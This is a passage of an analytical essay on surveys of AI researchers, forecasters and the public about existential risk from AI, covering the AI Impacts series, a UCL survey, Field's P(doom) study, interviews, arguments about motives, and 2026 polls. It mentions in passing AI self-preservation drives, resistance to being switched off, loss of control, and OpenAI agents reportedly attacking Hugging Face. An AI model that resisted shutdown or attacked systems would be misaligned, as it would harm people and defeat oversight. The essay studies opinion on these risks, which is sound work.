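AI Impacts also asked respondents to judge a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with a highly advanced system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This question is closer to the dispute of the mid-2010s than any question about dates, because it tests opinion on a particular argument.

In 2023, 41 per cent of respondents called the problem very important, and another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field. Fifty-seven per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 rated it more important and more difficult than those in 2016.

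Most respondents agreed with Russell that the problem matters, but no majority thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Andrew Ng had taken roughly the same position when he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no way to work on it productively. Respondents may have shared his reason, or they may have thought that enough people were already working on it.

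The large majorities for safety research do not settle this either. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so a respondent who cared only about unreliable medical software could ask for more of it. In 2019, a different team found that 68 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted a higher priority for safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes safety in that survey as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. If the two questions are close enough to compare, most of the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT's release. The 2016 figure is the least reliable of the four because it is based on 167 answers.

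Support for safety research is also different from support for slowing AI progress. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic; 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two results don't establish a trend because AI Impacts had not offered stopping as an answer.

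### What the 3 per cent measures

In March 2026, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3 per cent of AI researchers prioritise existential risk, which seems to contradict the findings above.

The survey is bigger than any of the AI Impacts waves. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. Most of the questions offered fixed answers, but the 3 per cent comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

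The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. About 126 people (3.4 per cent) gave answers coded as "existential risk", which covered extinction and comparable catastrophes. A typical answer was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Respondents were asked for a single worry and given no list, so the figure does not measure how many believe the risk is real or worry about it at all.

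The result also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI", which covers superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent), and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent). Since an answer could fall into several categories, between 4 and about 10 per cent of respondents named at least one of the four. Some of the answers under alignment were about present systems, so the share worried about superintelligence is probably closer to the lower end of that range.

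Only a minority named extinction, but no other worry had a majority either. The largest category was malicious use, with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 per cent and misinformation with 8.8 per cent. Hype, or exaggerated claims about AI, had 5.1 per cent, which was still more than extinction.

A hypothetical example shows how this fits with a median of 5 per cent. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and 40 say 1 per cent, 25 say 5 per cent, 25 say 10 per cent and 10 say 30 per cent. When the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 5 per cent, so the median is 5 per cent.

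Suppose the same 100 people are then asked what worries them most. Three of the ten most pessimistic say extinction. The other seven worry more about criminals using AI for fraud, which they think is certain, than about extinction, which they think probably won't happen. The remaining 90 name misinformation, lost jobs, bias and so on. So 3 per cent name extinction, although nobody has changed their mind between the two questions.

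Conversely, if the 97 who named something else had all thought extinction impossible, the median would be zero and the share would still be 3 per cent. We can infer almost nothing about the median from a low share, so the only way to find out whether researchers consider the risk negligible is to ask them directly.

Respondents in both surveys put misinformation well ahead of rogue AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 83 per cent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 and 43 per cent for two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe. AI Impacts' respondents could express concern about both risks, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked theirs to pick one.

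O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, "rather than potential superintelligence". This is hard to accept because, when they asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it, 51 per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed. People who believe AGI is inevitable may disagree about what follows, but they have not ruled out a technology that is far from normal. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and were also keener to develop AI as quickly as possible.

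### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Researchers who publish at conferences are only one group of experts. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending a summit on the subject estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent. They gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033.

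Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, give lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. AI experts in the same study put it at 3 per cent, and specialists in existential risk put it at 4.75 per cent.

These figures are not for exactly the same event. The safety leaders' estimates also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, and most of the AI Impacts questions had no deadline. But the superforecasters and the safety leaders differ by a factor of about 65, which is probably too much for the definitions to explain. Few people who think extinction very unlikely would spend a career trying to prevent it or travel to a summit about it, so we should expect a high median among safety leaders even if they are wrong. We should also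 expect one if studying the problem closely makes people more worried for good reasons, and we can't tell from the median alone which has happened.

Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 99 per cent had worked on AI risk for at least two years and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that a study, presumably this one, found a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. In that study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack would count.

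*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes monthly surveys of a broader group of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The public's forecasts were lower than the experts' in 71 per cent of cases. For example, the experts thought that generative AI could assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent.

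Forecast dates also depend on which experts are surveyed. The safety leaders' date of 2033 for AGI is nine years earlier than the AI Impacts respondents' date of 2042 for "every task". The choice of experts may not explain the whole gap, because the safety leaders answered 14 months later and "every task" includes physical work, which probably makes it the harder test.

### The dispute over probability questions

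O'Donovan and colleagues object to the form of the questions in the AI Impacts series as well as to the results. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as though they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. It also gives respondents no way to say that a different risk is the one that matters. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Scientific American made a similar complaint about the 2023 wave, after headlines that AI had a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

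Grace and colleagues concede part of this, describing their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and warning that the predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. They also report that when other researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million if the question included example odds of other unlikely events. People without a reference point may write 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it".

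AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, replies that the finding does not depend on one wording. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in two ways, and there were four wordings in all. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the fourth.

This counters the charge that AI Impacts got a high number by choosing alarming wording. It doesn't address the worry about reference points, because all four wordings asked for a percentage without giving example odds. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, would be less easily swayed than college graduates. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, though practice with small probabilities might be expected to lower them. But people who already fear something tend to think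 about it more, so this finding is weak support for their view. A better test would give example odds to half of the respondents in the next survey.

In a 2022 survey that did not involve estimating probabilities, 36 per cent of responding researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about one in 20 of those invited took part.

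Rewording the question can create new problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist could give that answer either because they saw a 23 per cent chance of a future that everybody would call rapid, or because they were certain of a middling future that 23 per cent of the panel would call rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

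Critics also argue that unworried researchers ignore such surveys. A reader made this point in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), noting that only 15 per cent of those invited had responded. But Grace's team paid people to take part, and only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject are unlikely to have dominated the sample. The objection applies at least as strongly to the University College London survey, which had half the response rate and paid nobody.

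Open questions, such as the one that produced the 3 per cent figure, are useful to a government that wants to know which harms researchers would mention first. But a government deciding whether it can ignore extinction needs to know how many researchers consider the risk negligible, and it can learn that only from a probability question like the one AI Impacts asked.

### How well the forecasts have held up

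Some forecasts of AI progress made over the past decade can now be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check in time for the result to be useful.

AI Impacts respondents gave an earlier date for HLMI in each new wave. If forecasters use all their evidence well, their next revision should be as likely to go one way as the other, so three moves in the same direction are a hint that the dates in the earlier surveys were too late. The hint is weak, since two of the moves were large but one was only a single year. Forecasts for specific skills mostly moved the other way: of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the expected dates for 15 had moved further away by the later waves. Judged by the later forecasts, the researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have been too optimistic about many narrow tasks but to have expected HLMI too late.

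More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute said results since the survey closed, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

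Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 progress about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests leave out.

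In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey collectively gave a 10 per cent chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2027. If it does not arrive by then, that will be consistent with the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance. If it does, that would call into question the view of about half of the researchers that some occupations would not be automated until the next century.

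## What explains the differences among researchers

Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Both are computer scientists who have argued about the subject for years, so the wording of a survey question can't explain the gap. One common explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Other explanations are the AI field's history of broken promises and what each side has to gain.

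### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field, a fellow on a Cambridge AI safety programme, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and got 111 replies. Respondents said how well they knew eight technical terms and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements drew on Yampolskiy's classification of objections. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

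| Statement | Share who agreed | Average rating, safety researchers | Average rating, academics | Average rating, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
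| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
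| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect AI to develop drives for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

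The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 means that one answer predicts the other perfectly. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, because the shares who agreed with each statement, 77 and 43 per cent, add up to 120. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent may think that other people exaggerate it and still want researchers to work on it.

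Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, but safety researchers answered differently. The safety group probably had seven people, since every average in its column is a whole number divided by seven. Most of them came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. People who apply for such a fellowship are usually already worried about AI, so a wide gap is unsurprising.

Field attributes scepticism mainly to unfamiliarity with safety research. For each term, the next table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The fourth term, coherent extrapolated volition, is the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

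| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and at least 37 per cent knew something about it. Field overstates their ignorance in the abstract, which gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.

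Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought that AI could always be turned off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The first group had only about 25 people, so 15 per cent of it is three or four people. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, though Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong.

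Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to look the arguments up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this self-selection can be. Before a discussion at Harvard, the audience gave a median estimate of between 40 and 60 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent in answer to a similar question.

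The seven safety researchers may also account for most of Field's correlation. They rated their agreement that the risks are overstated nearly two points lower, on average, than the academics and industry researchers did. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, which Field measured from 0 to 4, the two differences would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

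People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although only a fifth knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. More than two-fifths were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the standard name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples, but many of them must have done this without using the name. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that worry comes from not knowing enough about machine learning.

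Field's survey also included an experiment to test whether a short reading could change respondents' level of concern. It randomly assigned each respondent an excerpt from Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance, and very different texts got similar reactions. Field took this as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to change, but it is weak evidence for that because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

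### Longer conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose nearly all of them from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

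Fifty-five of the researchers called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those had never heard of AI alignment. Roughly six in ten of the researchers who had heard of it accepted the argument, compared with a little over half of those who had not. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes this link between familiarity and sympathy as weak but fairly robust.

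Researchers who rejected the arguments often said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would design such an objective. Rodney Brooks, Steven Pinker and LeCun had given similar reasons. So researchers who had just heard the arguments could understand them and still dispute their premises.

When Gates wrote to the interviewees five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests a long conversation can have more effect than a short text. But there was no comparison group, and the interviewees whose beliefs changed may not have become more worried.

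In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to examine why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information did not cause the disagreement, because if it had, so much exposure to opposing views would have changed people's beliefs more.

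The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may have been harder to persuade than a typical researcher. But the sceptics among them had heard the case for concern at length and still put the risk far below 1 per cent. Unfamiliarity with that case may explain why some researchers have no settled opinion, but it doesn't explain these sceptics' low estimates.

### Different expectations of the technology

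Gates found that believing AGI will arrive at all predicted worry about it better than familiarity did. This belief seemed to be close to a prerequisite for worry, and researchers who expected AGI sooner were more interested in working on alignment. This fits Field's finding that safety researchers were much more likely than others to think existing methods could produce AGI. Someone who expects AGI soon has a reason both to worry and to read about the danger, so reading and worry could be correlated even if reading changed nobody's mind.

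Some of the disagreement is about timing. Even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies about 40 per cent of the root causes of disagreement about extinction from AI as different models of cause and effect, 26 per cent as different forecasts and only 11 per cent as different values. This suggests that evidence could narrow the dispute, though it doesn't explain why people with similar training expect such different things.

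Ability doesn't seem to explain the differences either. Gates found that researchers at higher-ranked universities, and those cited more often, were more sympathetic to the arguments. Gates made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some of these links may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that only weaker researchers take the risk seriously.

### Broken promises and lost funding

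Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already criticising them in 1965. In 1973 the critical Lighthill report prompted the British Science Research Council to slash its support for AI. Another boom in the 1980s ended in disappointment at the end of the decade. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters", and some still feared another in 2008.

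Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, argues that researchers learned from the AI winters that general AI was much harder to build than their predecessors had expected, and came to fear that more hype would lead to another loss of funding. The difficulty is a reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, but the fear of losing funding is only a reason to avoid talking about it, and would be just as strong if superintelligence were five years away. An outsider can rarely tell which of the two explains a particular researcher's caution.

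If memories of the AI winters caused the scepticism, older researchers should be more sceptical than younger ones. The evidence is mixed. AI Impacts' 2022 survey found more concern among people early in their careers, as the explanation predicts. In Gates's interviews, age made little difference, and those who rejected the arguments were, if anything, slightly younger. Half of Gates's interviewees were about 30 or under, too young to have worked through either winter, so any caution about funding must have come from their teachers. The explanation probably fits the senior researchers of 2009 and 2016 better, such as the AAAI fellows whom Oren Etzioni surveyed.

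Baum also noted in 2018 that the boom had made the fear of losing funding less relevant, because AI researchers no longer had to defend the value of their field. Professional pressure may now lead people in some places to hide their doubts. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who works with AI writes that people in policy discussions apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts, though this is one person's experience.

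### Who gains from doubt

Baum calls scepticism intellectual when its purpose is to understand the question better, and politicised when people voice it publicly for another purpose. The same statement can do both. He was concerned mainly with companies that sell something profitable and risky. Beginning in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was scientifically unsettled, to avoid regulation of cigarettes. Other industries later did the same over acid rain and global warming. They aimed at officials and the public, and didn't need to convince scientists.

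Baum thought that this strategy could work even better for superintelligence. The people who know most about the technology are those who would build it, and he compared relying on them to leaving research on tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop. Many AI researchers were also sincere sceptics with no ties to industry, and companies could quote them. Nobody had a theory of intelligence that might settle the question, comparable to the fairly simple physics that climate scientists could rely on. Some of the companies also ran the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

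In 2018, Baum looked for politicised scepticism about superintelligence and found hints of it, but no campaign. Some academics played down superintelligence in ways that might protect their field, and technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the danger while their companies faced possible regulation. Baum also cited Pinker, but admitted that he had no evidence of Pinker's motives. Nobody was running advertisements, and sceptics mostly did not attack the character of the researchers who were worried. A survey of 45 projects to build AGI found only two that were dismissive of the risks.

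Baum has an interest of his own because he heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies superintelligence among other dangers. He said he was not taking sides on whether the sceptics were right, and warned that scepticism could be correct even when someone used it for political ends.

### Who gains from alarm

The opposite charge is that companies and safety organisations benefit from fear. The fullest recent version is *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema by O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork. He argues that when executives such as Sam Altman warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to be trusted with it. He says this helps them raise huge sums and avoid democratic control, and draws attention away from existing harms, such as software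 that monitors warehouse workers' movements and dismisses those who fall behind.

O'Sullivan extends the charge to safety organisations. Donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses careful calculation to try to do the most good, have paid for much AI safety research and helped place sympathetic people in government. He thinks this explains the spread of concern about superintelligence better than expert agreement does. Grba similarly accuses institutes that study AI's dangers of helping the industry spread speculation. O'Sullivan concedes that early work on superintelligence clarified questions about control that later proved useful.

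His account of where the money came from can be correct without explaining why people believe what they do. Most of the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did not work for safety organisations, yet their median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent. Donors may also have funded the research because they found the arguments convincing, just as governments fund cancer research because they think cancer is dangerous.

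### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

The tobacco comparison fits the leading AI companies badly. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 letter in which their own employees warned of a loss of control, whereas a company following the tobacco strategy would have cast doubt on the danger as demands for regulation grew. The comparison may fit other businesses better, such as those behind the US Chamber of Commerce, which dismissed fears of rogue AI in 2016. But the Chamber may well have believed what it said.

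O'Sullivan's account fits some of what happened after he published it. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is close to what he would have expected, with much talk of danger and little outside control. His account fits less well with the companies' support for tools to slow AI development, though that support has so far not required them to give anything up.

People who make this charge also assume that the companies and their critics have the same interests. In 2016, safety organisations asked for research grants that they were well placed to receive, but by October 2025 many worried people wanted a ban on developing superintelligence. A company may benefit if investors believe its product could transform the world, but not if governments ban the product.

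Newport doesn't want to defend the companies, but he doubts that money explains most of their behaviour. He considered whether OpenAI's interest in going public had encouraged it to take the risks that led to the Hugging Face attack. After talking to people connected to the AI companies, he came to believe that much of the irresponsibility came from a sincere commitment to futurist ideas. His sources might be mistaken or protecting their employers, but sincere belief would explain why the companies keep building AI while warning that it is dangerous.

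More generally, we can't use a company's public statements to test whether it is acting from self-interest if denying AI's dangers and warning about them both count as evidence that it is. Baum predicted that companies might try to avoid regulation either by denying the dangers or by expressing concern to look responsible, as polluters do when they advertise their environmental work. A company's lobbying would be better evidence, especially if it supported binding rules that delayed its own products, or opposed in private what it had supported in public.

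O'Sullivan's best evidence concerns conduct of this kind. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. This is good evidence that commercial interests could defeat an attempt to restrain the company's chief executive, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI was lying about the danger.

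### What a motive can show

A person's motive for making a claim is a reason to give the claim less weight, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is catastrophically dangerous, and a company that makes it issues a warning. If the company was 90 per cent likely to issue that warning whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors, the outsider has learned nothing about the danger and should stay at 10 per cent. Lowering the estimate to 5 per cent would be a mistake, because the warning was no more likely if the technology was safe.

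Now suppose an employee will lose money by giving the warning, and had a 30 per cent chance of speaking out if the danger was real and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so an outsider who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to 25 per cent. The same calculation applies to reassurance. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, its assurance is no evidence of safety. A safety organisation that says a danger is smaller than it had thought deserves more attention.

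A researcher's stake in the answer matters most when people have to take the researcher's word for something, such as an estimate of the probability of extinction. It matters much less for an argument whose steps they can check. The argument about the off switch, for example, depends on the machine's goal and what it can predict, so its soundness doesn't depend on who published it. Motives can still affect which arguments people hear and which experiments get funding, so it is worth knowing who pays for the research. But an official who refused to listen to anyone with a stake in the answer would have to exclude most of the people who build these systems and many who study their dangers.

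## What the public thinks, in polls and experiments

The public has less money and reputation at stake in this dispute than AI companies or safety organisations, but most people also know less about the technology. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, was one of the first detailed surveys of public views. YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for it in June 2018. Of these, 34 per cent expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity on balance, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26 per cent expected it to be good. Thirty-one per cent supported developing it, 27 per cent were opposed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

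### Whether the public has become more worried

Quinnipiac University polled 1,819 American adults between 18 and 22 May 2023, and 54 per cent said AI would threaten humanity while 31 per cent said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

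Quinnipiac changed the question between 2023 and 2026, so the 19-point increase may not reflect a change in opinion. In 2023 people had to choose between threat and help, so someone who expected AI to do more good than harm would have said "help". In 2026 the same person could say they were somewhat concerned without having changed their mind.

Questions that pollsters repeat word for word are better evidence of a trend, and the answers to these changed little in 2026. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms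 not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be chance. Neither question was about losing control of AI, so fear of that may still have grown over the summer.

### How many people fear extinction

Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about the end of humanity in three different ways. Politico polled 2,064 adults (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran another poll together (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), and Quinnipiac ran the third.

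| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

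These polls could support headlines saying that anywhere from 17 to 73 per cent of Americans fear for humanity's survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico as reporting that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Politico reached that figure by adding up its top three answers, including the 26 per cent who saw only a moderate risk.

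The poll results are much closer if we count only the stronger answers. Politico's top two answers total 37 per cent, Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group is 38 per cent and the ABC poll's "high risk" group is 33 per cent. So roughly a third of American adults seem to be seriously worried about extinction, and perhaps another third are worried to some degree.

These answers are not probabilities, so the 73 per cent doesn't show that the public is more alarmed than researchers. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 or 10 per cent, and could honestly have told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat concerned".

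It is also unclear how many people are thinking of a machine that escapes control. Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in YouGov's survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted from 16 to 18 September. The national security practitioners surveyed that summer also put deliberate misuse first.

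In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, Russian Field worked with the website Naked Science to ask whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent called them definitely justified and 41 per cent rather justified, while 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) puts the combined share who called them justified at "more than 60 per cent", though the two figures add up to 59.

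Older Russians were more worried than younger ones. Sixty-eight per cent of those over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States, young adults are more pessimistic. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. In June, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reported a similar pattern in Pew's data. The Russian and American questions differ, since someone can dislike what AI does to society without expecting it to escape control. But the opposite age patterns are a reason not to explain either country's result by something general about youth, such as greater familiarity with the technology.

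### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Americans have favoured slower AI development since at least 2023. That year YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger AI regulation. Seventy-two per cent wanted to slow development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In a newer poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

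Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Two weeks later Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only cautious answer would probably prefer something milder. CBS News reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely.

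Majorities are larger in polls about superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. In September 2026, 68 per cent of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

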